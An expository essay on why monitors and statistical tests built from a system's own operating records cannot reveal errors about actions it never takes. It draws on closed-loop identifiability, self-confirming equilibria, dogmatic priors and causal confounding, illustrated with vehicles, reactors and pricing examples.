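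Each of their monitors outputs a *confidence* between 0 and 1 rather than a verdict. This number estimates the probability that the monitor's assumption holds, given the observations so far. Another function combines these numbers into one confidence in A, for example by multiplying them.

Two quantities connect A with safety. Among real runs that the model cannot produce, at most a fraction e₁ are safe. Among the model's runs that break A, at most a fraction e₂ are safe. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that a real run outside the model restricted by A is then safe with probability at most

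e₁ + e₂.

If e₁ is 0.05 and e₂ is 0.10, for example, a run that breaks the assumptions has at most a 15 per cent chance of being safe. This limits the share of a perfect assumption monitor's alarms that are false, not the chance of an accident. When e₁ + e₂ is small, a run that breaks the assumptions is nearly always unsafe. For an imperfect monitor, whose confidence in A is off by at most e₃ on average, they show that this confidence is off by at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃ when used to predict safety.

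Another of their theorems limits overconfidence, which matters more for preventing accidents. Suppose A guarantees safety, and the monitor never overstates the probability of A by more than e. Safety is at least as probable as A, so the monitor never overstates the probability of safety by more than e either. If e is 0.03, the system is safe in at least 92 per cent of the cases where the monitor reports 0.95.

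They tested the method on two simulated systems. In the *mountain car*, a standard exercise, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and "safe" meant reaching the top within 110 steps. The other system was an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from it. For each system, one monitor estimated whether the system's state, and for the car also its sensor noise, lay in the region where the proof had succeeded. The other monitor tested statistically whether the latest observations fitted the model. To break the assumptions, the researchers sometimes made the hill steeper, and in a third of the underwater runs a fin could get stuck and limit how fast the vehicle turned.

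The product of the two monitors' confidences predicted safety better than either monitor alone. The scores here are the chance that a randomly chosen safe case receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing scores 0.5. For the mountain car, the monitors scored 0.70 and 0.67, and the product scored 0.78. For the underwater vehicle, they scored 0.80 and 0.66, and the product scored 0.82. When the assumptions failed, the mountain car was still safe 18 per cent of the time and the underwater vehicle 6 per cent, so broken assumptions were a good warning of failure.

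The confidence figures were less reliable. The researchers grouped the product's outputs into ten bands and compared each band's average with how often the system was safe. In the worst band, the average was about 18 percentage points too high on both systems. The bounds for combined monitors also require the assumptions to be independent of each other once the combined confidence is known, which was only approximately true in their tests.

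Ruchkin and colleagues suggest that a system should respond to low confidence by switching to a backup controller, carrying out a recovery manoeuvre or asking a person for help. The two assumptions in each case study do not cover how well such a backup would work.

The monitors can also miss faults in the everyday controller's own equipment. In every underwater test, the vehicle was heading towards the pipe and needed a sharp left turn, so the controller soon commanded more turning than a stuck fin could deliver, and the mismatch could show up in the observations. On a long straight stretch, the controller would command only small corrections. The second monitor uses only the last four observations, and its confidence before calibration is 1 whenever they match the model. That confidence could therefore stay at 1 for a vehicle with a stuck fin until its next sharp turn.

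Calibration would not reliably fix this. It adjusts a monitor's output using records of whether the assumption was true at each moment. In a simulation, the researchers know when the fin is stuck because they programmed the fault. But if a real vehicle has travelled straight for a month, its records may not show whether the fin was stuck.

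## Why can a safe world and an unsafe world produce the same runs?

A monitor can output "false" only when a run contradicts the claim outright. A statistical test can also reject a model when the recorded events are possible but would be very improbable if the model were true, though it occasionally raises a false alarm. No test can detect a weak emergency brake from everyday records if the everyday policy never uses the brake and the brake's weakness affects nothing else in the record.

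### The proof

Let m be the world model and w the actual world. Each gives a probability for the next state s′ after action a in state s, written m(s′ | s, a) and w(s′ | s, a). To keep the proof short, assume that there are finitely many states and that a state includes everything the sensors record. According to the model, a run s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, … has the probability

P_m(run) = ρ(s₀) · π(a₀ | h₀) · m(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | h₁) · m(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

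Here ρ is the distribution of starting states, π is the policy, and h₀, h₁, … are the histories up to each step. The probability in the actual world, P_w(run), has the same form with w in place of m. The factors ρ and π are unchanged because the same system starts in the same way.

Suppose that m and w agree on every state-action pair that the policy could visit if the model were true. If a run has positive probability in the model, the policy can visit every pair in that run, so each factor m(s′ | s, a) equals the corresponding w(s′ | s, a), and the two products are equal.

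Runs that are impossible in the model also have probability 0 in the world. The probabilities of the model's possible runs add up to 1, and each of those runs has the same probability in the world, so no probability is left for any other run. The model and the world therefore have the same distribution over runs.

A test is a rule that rejects the model after some runs and not after others. Let R be the set of runs after which it rejects. If the test has false-alarm rate α, then P_m(R) ≤ α, and so

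P_w(R) = P_m(R) ≤ α.

With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test has at most a 5 per cent chance of rejecting the false model. This is no better than ignoring the records and rejecting the model at random 5 per cent of the time.

We can construct an unsafe world by taking a model in which the fallback works and changing only the entries for the fallback, so that it fails. If the everyday policy never uses the fallback, both versions produce the same runs.

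The proof covers every possible rule, including a neural network or a panel of experts with unlimited time. It also covers the pooled records of a fleet under the same policy, because the fleet can be treated as one large system. A model that allows a set of distributions instead of one is even harder to reject, since the world only has to match one member of the set.

The proof does not cover evidence from outside the runs, such as a laboratory test of the brake, which can help tell the two worlds apart. A new sensor can also help, but only if its readings during everyday operation would differ between the two worlds.

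### Watching for longer

This test is run once, after a fixed number of steps, but a monitor checks the record continually, which changes the chance of a false alarm. If a researcher repeats a conventional 5 per cent test after each new batch of data and stops at the first significant result, that chance rises well above 5 per cent. The practice is common. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, in which 56 per cent admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

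Their paper surveys tests that remain valid however often someone looks at the data. It explains them as a betting game in which a sceptic starts with one unit of money and bets against the model. Before each observation, the sceptic spends the whole fortune on a bet that assigns a payoff to every possible outcome. No payoff may be negative, and the price of the bet is its expected payoff according to the model. If the model is true, no strategy makes money on average, so a large fortune is evidence against the model.

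The sceptic's fortune is an example of an *e-process*. An e-process is a non-negative quantity E, updated after every observation, whose expected value is at most 1 whenever one stops, provided that the model is true. The rule for stopping may use everything seen so far. *Ville's inequality* then gives

P_m(E ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

A monitor that raises the alarm when E reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, even if it runs forever. *Betting on Bets* (2026) calls this chance the Ville error. Markov's inequality gives the same limit for a single moment, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes the inequality behind this limit as extending Markov's to all times at once.

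Such a monitor works well when the model is wrong about something that happens every day. Suppose the model assigns an event a probability of 0.5 at each step, but its probability in the world is 0.6. The best bet against the model multiplies the fortune by the ratio of the world's probability to the model's, which is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 if the event happens and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 if it does not. The logarithm of the fortune grows by about 0.02 per step on average, so the fortune reaches 20 after roughly 150 steps.

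If the two worlds agree on every pair the policy visits, the ratio is 1 at every step, and the best strategy always leaves the sceptic with exactly one unit. Any other strategy can win only by luck, and is equally likely to do so in both worlds. Whether the alarm sounds within n steps depends only on those steps, so for every n the probability that it does is the same in both worlds. As n grows, this probability approaches the probability that the alarm ever sounds, which is therefore also the same in both worlds and is at most α.

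Some sequential tests are certain to reject a false hypothesis eventually, a property statisticians call power one. No test with α below 1 can have power one here.

### Actions taken rarely

Many policies take an action very rarely rather than never. Suppose that the two worlds differ only in the effect of one action, and that at each step the policy takes it with probability p, whatever has happened before. Until the first time it does so, the two worlds behave identically. The probability that n steps include the action is therefore the same in both:

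1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Any rejection in the actual world comes either from a run without the action or from a run with it. Runs without the action are equally probable in both worlds, so they contribute at most α. Runs with the action contribute at most their total probability. Hence

P_w(R) ≤ α + 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in a million and n is 100,000, the chance that the record includes the action is about 9.5 per cent. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate then has at most a 14.5 per cent chance of finding the error, even if a single use of the action would expose it beyond doubt. The record must run to about 700,000 steps before it is more likely than not to include the action, and to about 3 million for a 95 per cent chance.

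A fleet can reach such numbers, since a thousand vehicles that take 100,000 steps each will together use the action about 100 times. But if p is 0, a larger fleet does not help, and uses of the action in other situations do not count.

One use of the action may not be enough to expose the error. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) gives an exact formula for how far apart the two distributions of runs are. It measures the distance by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* KL(P, Q), which is the average of ln(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P and is 0 when P and Q are equal. In the notation used here, the formula is

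KL(P_m, P_w) = Σ E_m[N(s, a)] · KL(m(· | s, a), w(· | s, a)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of state and action, and E_m[N(s, a)] is the number of visits to the pair that the model predicts on average. A pair with no visits adds nothing to the sum, however much the two worlds differ there.

Suppose that a fallback works 99 times in 100 according to the model, but only 90 times in 100 in the world. The divergence for one use is

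0.99 · ln(0.99/0.90) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.10) ≈ 0.071.

With p and n as before, the policy uses the fallback 0.1 times on average, so the total is about 0.0071. The same paper uses a second inequality, which states that a test's yes-or-no results can differ between the two worlds no more than the runs do. For a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, this limits the chance of finding the error to about 8 per cent, compared with 14.5 per cent under the simpler bound.

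The formula also answers the objection that two real worlds hardly ever agree exactly on everything the policy does. Light braking, for instance, gives a very weak clue about the grip in reserve. If the two worlds differ by one millionth per step on this measure, the total after 100,000 steps is 0.1, and a 5 per cent test has at most about a 21 per cent chance of telling them apart. After 100 million steps the total is 100, and the formula no longer rules out a reliable test. Weak clues can therefore add up, but an engineer can use them only by knowing how the small everyday difference relates to the untried action.

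### A system that acts all the time

A controller that corrects its course at every step might seem to test its model constantly. Consider a chemical reactor whose temperature differs from its target by x degrees. The controller adjusts the cooling or heating by an amount u, and one step later the difference is

x′ = ax + bu + noise.

The number a tells how the difference would develop if the controller did nothing. If a is more than 1, excess heat feeds on itself. The number b tells how strongly an adjustment affects the temperature. Let the controller respond in proportion to the difference, with u = −kx. Then

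x′ = (a − bk)x + noise.

The runs determine a − bk and the size of the noise, but not a and b separately. Suppose the everyday controller uses k = 1, the model has a = 1.2 and b = 0.5, and the true values are a = 2.7 and b = 2.0. Then a − bk is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 in the model and 2.7 − 2.0 = 0.7 in the real reactor. In both, the difference shrinks by 30 per cent per step, apart from the noise. The real reactor is far more unstable than the model but also responds four times as strongly to each adjustment, and at k = 1 the model's two errors cancel.

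Now an alarm sounds, and a fallback with k = 2 takes over. It corrects twice as strongly, which seems cautious. The table shows the factor that multiplies the difference at each step. The difference shrinks toward zero if the factor is between −1 and 1, and grows if the factor is outside that range.

| Controller | Factor in the model | Factor in the world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No control (k = 0) | 1.2 | 2.7 |
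| Weaker control (k = 0.5) | 0.95 | 1.7 |
| Everyday control (k = 1) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fallback (k = 2) | 0.2 | −1.3 |

In the model, the fallback removes 80 per cent of the difference at each step, but in the real reactor it overcorrects. Without noise, a reactor that is 1 degree too hot becomes 1.3 degrees too cold, then 1.69 degrees too hot, and after ten steps almost 14 degrees too hot. A gentler fallback with k = 0.5 would also fail, because the real reactor would heat up faster than the controller could cool it. A proof based on the model would accept any k between 0.4 and 4.4, but the real reactor needs a k between 0.85 and 1.85.

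The same theorem, extended to continuous states, covers this case. In every state x, the everyday controller always takes the action −x, and the two worlds agree for that action. Every other action in that state is untried, so the theorem applies to any test of the reactor's records. The size of the hidden error is the error in b multiplied by the change in k, so it grows as the fallback differs more from everyday control. Here it is 1.5 × 1, which explains the drop from 0.2 to −1.3.

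Noise does not help tell the two worlds apart here, because when it changes x, the controller changes u to match, so the two never vary independently. In other systems, noise can help by moving the system into new states. Li (2019), in *Identification of Disturbed Control Systems*, finds that disturbances to the state generally make identification easier, whereas measurement errors make it harder.

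Even helpful disturbances may be too small to reveal an unknown parameter. In one of Li's examples, the parameter matters only when the state is farther than a distance C from zero, and no disturbance is larger than C. If the system starts at zero and the controller does nothing, each new state equals the latest disturbance, so the system never reaches the states where the parameter has an effect.

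### What engineers know about closed loops

Control engineers call a quantity *identifiable* if the distribution of the available data determines it uniquely. They have long known that feedback can make a quantity unidentifiable. *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop* (Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström, 1976) explains that this problem is common because safety or production requirements often prevent operators from switching off a controller while they measure the process.

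Gustavsson and colleagues give an example with the same structure as the reactor. If a and b fit the records, then so do a + γk and b + γ for any number γ. With k = 1 and γ = 1.5, this turns the model's 1.2 and 0.5 into the true 2.7 and 2.0. They stress that knowing k does not help. Even if the engineers at the reactor wrote the controller themselves, they could not separate a from b.

Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Control*, give the general version for systems with several state variables and inputs, where matrices A and B replace the two numbers. If u = Kx, then for any matrix Δ of the right size, the pair A − ΔK and B + Δ produces exactly the same behaviour as A and B:

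(A − ΔK) + (B + Δ)K = A + BK.

The number of entries in Δ is the number of state variables times the number of inputs. For a drone with 12 state variables and 4 inputs, A and B together have 192 entries and Δ has 48, so a 48-dimensional family of models fits the runs equally well.

Engineers can resolve the ambiguity if they know B from another source, because they can then calculate A from A + BK. At the reactor, a separate measurement showing that b is 2.0 would give a = 0.7 + 2.0 = 2.7. Engineers can also resolve the ambiguity by deliberately varying the actions.

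A controller that is too simple can make a closed-loop experiment uninformative, even when the input varies richly, according to DTU Compute's lecture slides *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2024). *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop* (Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung, 1975) gives the exact conditions under which identification succeeds for systems whose feedback is linear, noise-free and unchanging, and receives no outside signal.

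A small change to the reactor shows how a less simple controller can help. Suppose the controller reacts one step late, so that it sets u to −k times the previous difference x⁻. Then

x′ = ax − bkx⁻ + noise.

The current difference now shows the effect of a, and the previous one shows the effect of bk. Because noise keeps the two differences from being perfectly correlated, engineers who know k can estimate both a and b.

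But this works only if the reactor itself has no memory of the previous step. If the reactor's walls store heat, the next difference may also depend directly on x⁻ through an unknown number d. Engineers can then determine a and d − bk from the runs, but again not b. Gustavsson and colleagues point out that, in general, engineers need to know the true order of the system, roughly how many past steps directly affect the next one, before they can tell whether it is identifiable. They cannot settle this afterwards from the same data.

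Everyday control need not depend on telling the safe world from the unsafe one. In *Composite Learning Adaptive Control without Excitation Condition*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) design controllers that adjust their parameters as they run. They split the parameter error into an "excited" part, which has affected the behaviour so far, and an "unexcited" part, which has not. They prove that the state and the excited part converge to zero, while the unexcited part stays unchanged. The remaining error doesn't stop the controller from doing its task of keeping the state near zero, but it is a problem for a proof about a fallback that may cause that error to affect the behaviour.

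The hidden error can also affect which everyday policy is chosen. Polderman's *On the Necessity of Identifying the True Parameter in Adaptive LO Control* (1986) studies controllers that estimate a model and then act as if the estimate were true. It considers false models that exactly predict how the real system behaves under the control law that is best for the false model. Once the estimate reaches such a model, further data collected under that law cannot correct it.

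Polderman proved that, outside special cases, none of these false models leads to the right control law. Yet the running costs match the minimum that the false model predicts, so no one can tell from the records that a better law exists. *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Campi and Kumar, 1998) traces the problem to such a controller choosing its actions only to control the system, never to learn about it.

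## Why does further learning not correct the false belief?

Polderman's controllers stop learning because they use a false model to choose their actions, and those actions produce only data that fit the model. The same loop can arise in a choice between just two options.

Option A succeeds half the time, and the learner knows this. Option B succeeds 90 per cent of the time, but the learner has never tried it and has a Beta(1, 2) distribution over its success rate. The mean of a Beta(a, b) distribution is a/(a + b), so the learner expects B to succeed one time in three. Each success with B would add 1 to a, and each failure would add 1 to b.

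Suppose the learner always takes the option with the higher expected immediate reward. It takes A, because 1/2 is more than 1/3. The result gives no information about B, so the belief about B is still Beta(1, 2) in the next round, and the learner takes A again. After a million rounds it has about 500,000 successes instead of 900,000, and its estimate of B's success probability is still 1/3.

Two successes with B would be enough to overturn the false belief, changing it to Beta(3, 2), with a mean of 0.6. The probability that the first two attempts would both succeed is 81 per cent.

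### Beliefs that fit everything observed

Game theorists have studied this situation with several players. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines an equilibrium in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct along the path that play takes. Players never observe anything that contradicts their beliefs, but their beliefs about what would happen off the path may be false. The more familiar *Nash equilibrium* is stricter because it requires players to respond to beliefs that are correct off the path too.

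For example, a shopkeeper may keep prices high because they believe a nearby supermarket would answer any cut with a price war, when in fact it would not react. The shopkeeper correctly predicts what the supermarket does at current prices and never makes the cut that would expose the error. Likewise, the learner with two options never tries the option that would show its belief about the world to be false.

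Outside knowledge can remove the false belief. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine refine self-confirming equilibrium by letting players use what they know about their opponents' payoffs. A shopkeeper who knows that a price war would cost the supermarket more than it could gain may stop believing that the supermarket would start one, even if he never cuts a price.

It is hard to say in general when false beliefs off the equilibrium path are harmless. Levine and Fudenberg stated a theorem giving conditions under which a self-confirming equilibrium has the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium, but *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gives a counterexample to it.

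### Learners that plan ahead

The learner above ignores the future. A learner that plans ahead may accept a probable loss now for the chance of discovering a better option. If its goal is the most successes over a fixed number of rounds, working backwards from the last round shows that it should start with B when at least 11 rounds remain and otherwise stay with A. But if there are exactly 11 rounds and its first attempt at B fails, it should choose A for the other ten. This happens 10 per cent of the time, even though B is much better than A.

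Even with unlimited time, a learner may never correct a false belief if later rewards count for less. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studied a seller who does not know how demand depends on price. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) summarises Rothschild's finding that a seller who chooses optimally from a finite set of prices over an infinite horizon may never learn the true demand. Rothschild called this *incomplete learning*. After repeated early failures at one price, the discounted gain from trying it again may be smaller than the expected loss. The optimal seller then gives up on that price, even if the failures were bad luck.

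Harrison and colleagues also show how learning can stop when the seller may charge any price in a range. In one of their examples, the probability of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. A seller who assigns the second formula a probability of 2/3, and maximises immediate expected revenue, will charge exactly 1. Both formulas give a 0.5 probability of a sale at that price, so the next customer's decision doesn't change the seller's belief, and the seller charges 1 again. If the first formula is true, the best price is about 0.78 and would earn 9 per cent more. If the second is true, the best price is about 1.33 and would earn 7 per cent more.

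The exact condition for getting stuck is known for a broad class of learners. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) analyzes a "greedy" learner with a finite set of candidate descriptions of the rewards, one of them true. In each round, the learner picks the candidate that best fits the data and takes the best action under that candidate. A *decoy* is a false candidate that makes an inferior action look best but predicts that action's average reward correctly. In the two-option example, any candidate that gives A a success rate of 0.5 and B a lower one is a decoy.

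If there is a decoy, the learner has a positive, though possibly very small, probability of taking the inferior action forever, even after it has sampled every action once. Without a decoy, its total loss grows at most logarithmically with time. Background knowledge can rule decoys out. For example, a learner that knew the two success rates added up to 1.4 could infer B's rate of 0.9 from A's rate of 0.5.

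### When no candidate is true

All these learners have the truth among the possibilities they consider. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, drop that assumption. In their equilibrium, each player acts optimally given a belief, and the belief contains only the models that come closest to the truth among those the player considers. For a single player, they measure the distance of a model θ as

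K(θ) = Σ σ(x) · KL(Q(· | x), Q_θ(· | x)).

Here σ(x) is how often the player takes action x, Q gives the true probabilities of its consequences, and Q_θ gives the model's. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section. An untried action has σ(x) = 0, so errors about it add nothing to the distance. Every Berk–Nash equilibrium is also self-confirming if the true model is among the candidates. Otherwise, players can remain wrong even about actions they take all the time.

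Esponda and Pouzo give the example of an instructor who praises or criticises a student's performance and then watches the student perform again. The two performances are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the feedback has no effect. The instructor, however, believes that

next performance = previous performance + effect of the feedback + noise.

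A good performance tends to be followed by a worse one, and a bad performance by a better one. The instructor mistakes this regression to the mean for the effect of praise and criticism. Undeserved feedback also harms the instructor's reputation, by a constant κ times the performance's distance from average. If κ is about 1.8, the instructor praises only performances more than one standard deviation above average and criticises the other 84 per cent. In equilibrium, the instructor believes that criticism improves the next performance by about 0.29 and praise worsens it by about 1.53.

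More trials of praise would not help, because the instructor already uses both actions regularly. The model predicts that the next performance rises one for one with the previous one, but the two are in fact unrelated. The instructor's records contain evidence of this error, so a statistical monitor could detect it. The gentle vehicle's records contain no such evidence about its emergency brake.

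One might hope that a player who suspects every available model would escape. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, studies players with this suspicion. They judge an action by its worst case over many possible departures from their models, with a penalty that grows with the size of the departure. Suppose one action pays 1 with probability p and otherwise nothing, while another always pays 1/2. The player's model puts p at 1/2, so the two are equal on average. With a penalty of (p − 1/2)², the first action is worth the minimum of

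p + (p − 1/2)²,

which is 1/4, at p = 0. The second is still worth 1/2, so the cautious player prefers it.

Formenti's equilibrium allows only models that the feedback from equilibrium play cannot falsify. That excludes the instructor's model but still permits false beliefs about untried actions. Players judge those actions by beliefs they formed under their present actions, because they have no other experience. More informative feedback never adds equilibria and may remove some. Greater caution has no such consistent effect, and Formenti gives a counterexample to the idea that it always allows more self-confirming outcomes. The theory describes where learning may stop but not how players get there.

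### A prior that experience never contradicts

The trap does not depend on limited intelligence or a short list of models. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for AIXI, an idealised agent that assigns a prior probability to every computable environment, updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected discounted reward. AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not the value of other actions.

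Leike and Hutter choose any computable policy π and construct a prior that makes AIXI follow it. They start with an ordinary prior mixture of environments, ξ, and define a new environment, ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν produces the same observations and rewards as ξ. After the first deviation, every reward is 0 forever. They call this outcome "hell" and the prior that expects it *dogmatic*. The prior gives ν and ξ the weights 1/2 and ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. Their relative weights are therefore

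1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is a weighted average of future rewards. Deviating from π is worth 0 in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. For ε = 0.01, this bound is about 0.0099. The agent therefore follows π if π is worth more than ε.

While the agent follows π, each observation has the same probability in both environments. As in the proof about equal runs, the weights therefore never change, however much data the agent collects.

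The theorem requires a computable policy, bounded rewards, and finite sets of possible actions and observations. The agent must also continue to expect more than ε from π. If it expects less, it has little to lose and may deviate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves a version that holds for any Bayesian mixture over the class of environments. It pairs each environment with a copy that punishes deviations from π, and gives the copy much more weight.

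The theorem shows that a dogmatic prior exists for every computable policy, not that priors in practical use are dogmatic, so a sceptic can fairly object that these priors are contrived. Still, a bad prior does less damage to a system that only predicts, because a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only what follows the action it took. Leike and Hutter note that, for a deterministic computable sequence, switching between universal priors changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant.

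### A fallback wrongly believed to work

The learner with two options and the dogmatic agent are too pessimistic about what they have not tried. Acting on an overly optimistic belief usually exposes the error, but a system can remain too optimistic about a fallback it does not use.

The Lucas critique is the warning by economist Robert Lucas that a statistical relationship observed under one economic policy may fail under another. In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) trace both this problem and self-confirming equilibrium to false beliefs off the path of play. They find that a government that trusts the old relationship may change its policy and then see the results, whereas in a self-confirming equilibrium nobody makes the change.

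A vehicle that overestimates its emergency brake keeps a shorter distance, but it still has no reason to brake hard on a clear road.

Suppose the vehicle can keep either 25 or 50 metres clear, and the longer distance has a penalty of 1 unit per trip for lost time. Once in 100,000 trips, an obstacle appears at a distance where only the stronger brake would prevent a crash, and the penalty for a crash is a million units. According to the model, the shorter distance has no penalty. Its true penalty averages 10 units per trip, so the vehicle should keep the longer distance. But it makes about 100,000 trips on average before it observes anything that contradicts the model. Until then, its policy is the best response to its belief, and its belief is correct about everything it observes, as in a self-confirming equilibrium.

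A little doubt would make a test worthwhile. If the controller assigned a 5 per cent probability to the weaker brake, it would still keep the shorter distance, with an expected loss of 0.5 units per trip. It would learn which distance to keep by making a hard stop on an empty road, and this would reduce the expected loss to 0.05 units per trip. If the test itself caused a loss of 5 units, the reduction would make up for it within 12 trips.

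A model that fixes the braking rate at 8 m/s² excludes that doubt, so a controller that plans with it assigns no value to a test. In one respect this is worse than a dogmatic prior, which gives every environment some weight. The fixed model gives every other rate a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule cannot raise, so even a failed emergency stop would not lead the controller to the correct rate unless someone changed the model.

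### Accidents and outside changes

A chance disturbance can break the cycle by making the system take the untried action. Suppose a fault makes the learner take B once every 1,000 rounds. The learner starts to prefer B when its successes with B outnumber its failures by two. If B's true success rate is 0.9, this takes 2/(0.9 − 0.1) = 2.5 accidental trials on average, or about 2,500 rounds. Similarly, a passenger who hits the emergency button by mistake on an empty road could reveal that the vehicle needs 50 metres to stop.

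Varied surroundings can have the same effect if they change which action looks best, so they don't help a vehicle that brakes gently in every situation it meets. Slivkins and colleagues find that a greedy learner succeeds when rewards depend linearly on the situation and the situations are diverse enough, but fails in almost all cases when it knows only that similar situations give similar rewards.

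*On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2017) studies a decision maker who repeatedly estimates an unknown number and then acts as if the estimate were exact. The estimate can get stuck at a wrong value. Small variations in the actions prevent this, but similar fluctuations in the unknown number do not always do so. Learning resumes if the number drifts away from the wrong value faster than a critical rate. The paper also shows that the decision maker can escape without deliberate experiments by discarding old data at suitable times.

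In the two-option example, the learner never takes B, so it doesn't notice when B changes. If A's success rate falls below 1/3 and the learner notices, it switches to B.

Gentle braking needs only 2 m/s² of grip, so the vehicle's records likewise don't reveal variation in the road's grip between 4 and 8 m/s². If ice reduces the grip to 1.5 m/s², a gentle stop from 20 m/s takes 133 metres instead of 100, and a monitor can raise the alarm. But the 25-metre distance was already too short once the grip fell below 8 m/s².

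## Can records of other people's actions fill the gap?

The vehicle in the running example never brakes hard, but human drivers do. If the manufacturer also sells the car to human drivers, it may have records of thousands of hard stops, and it could check the world model's 25-metre prediction against those records.

The records are difficult to use because the drivers chose when to brake hard. Suppose they cover 1,000 stops from 20 m/s, 700 on dry roads and 300 on wet ones. Hard braking stops the car in 25 metres on a dry road and 50 metres on a wet one. The drivers could see the road surface, but the records don't include it. The drivers braked hard in 100 stops, all on dry roads, and gently in the other 900.

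All 100 hard stops took 25 metres, as the model predicts. But if someone had imposed hard braking at all 1,000 stops, 300 would have taken 50 metres. A more accurate model, which predicted 50 metres for three stops in ten, would fit these records worse than the false one.

### Confounding

The road surface in this example is a *confounder*, an unrecorded factor that influences both the choice of action and the outcome. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case with brake pads. Aggressive braking stops a car with new pads but makes a car with old pads skid. Drivers who know their pads are old avoid it, so a fleet's records show aggressive braking only where it works. Even if the engineers record the age of the pads, the weather may still be a confounder.

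Confounding can even make a harmful action look helpful. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2022) describes an invented population in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. Doctors prescribe it mostly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have. In the records, 74 per cent of treated patients survive, compared with 32 per cent of untreated ones. But only 25 per cent would survive if doctors treated everyone, compared with 40 per cent if they treated no one.

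An analyst can correct the error if the records include the symptom, because the doctors' choices are otherwise random. All treated patients with the symptom survive, but only about 1.6 per cent of treated patients without it do. The symptom occurs in 23.75 per cent of the population, so the survival rate if everyone took the drug is

0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016 ≈ 0.25.

Without the symptom in the records, the analyst can't separate the two groups and has only the misleading 74 per cent.

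### Why a system does not confound its own records

A system that chooses its actions from recorded inputs alone avoids this problem. Let h be the recorded history up to some moment, and g a hidden factor such as the road's grip. The grip may have influenced h, for instance by making the tyres slip a minute earlier. But once h is fixed, the policy chooses action a with probability π(a | h) whatever g is. By Bayes' rule,

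P(g | h, a) = π(a | h) · P(g | h) / π(a | h) = P(g | h).

Moments with the same history therefore have the same mix of good and bad grip whether or not the system took the action, so the outcomes recorded after the action match those that would follow if someone imposed it at any moment with that history.

The two factors π(a | h) cancel only if they are not zero. If the policy never takes action a after h, the formula gives 0/0, and there are no records to analyse. The gentle vehicle's records are unconfounded but contain no hard stops, and the drivers' records of hard stops are confounded.

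The log must also contain everything the policy used. If the vehicle bases its braking on camera images but logs only speeds and commands, a wet road visible in those images becomes a confounder. The same happens when a safety driver takes over after noticing something the sensors missed.

### More records of the same kind

The *Causal Hierarchy Theorem*, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues proved, shows that in general no number of records and no learning method, however powerful, will reveal the hidden factor.

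The theorem divides knowledge about a system into three layers: the distribution of the records ("seeing"), which interventional claims about imposed actions are true ("doing"), and which counterfactual claims about single past cases are true ("imagining").

For a given causal model, a higher layer *collapses* to a lower one if every model that matches the given model on the lower layer also matches it on the higher. If doing collapsed to seeing, the records would determine the effect of every action. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) formally states that the models where a collapse happens form a set of *measure zero*. Roughly, a model drawn at random from a smooth spread of possibilities has zero probability of being one of them.

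The theorem therefore covers almost all models. One exception is a lamp that always lights when its switch is on and never lights otherwise. Experiments with that switch also show what would have happened in each past case. An engineer could object that machines are not drawn at random, so a designed system might well be an exception.

Cornish and colleagues, however, prove a version without the "almost" for the step from records to the effect of one particular action. If there is any chance that people did something other than a, the records alone do not determine what would happen if a were imposed. They prove this by constructing a second world in which nothing changes at the 100 stops where drivers braked hard, but hard braking at the other 900 would have had some fixed result, such as a stop in 90 metres. The records are the same in both worlds because they show only what gentle braking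 did at those 900 stops.

The earlier proof about equal runs applies only when there is an action that the policy never takes. Here the gap remains even if drivers brake hard at 99 stops out of 100, although it then concerns only the one stop where they don't.

Larger neural networks don't fill the gap either. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) defines a class of networks that can represent every causal model with finitely many possible observations. It shows that the theorem still applies, so a network in this class can match the records perfectly and still predict the wrong effects of interventions.

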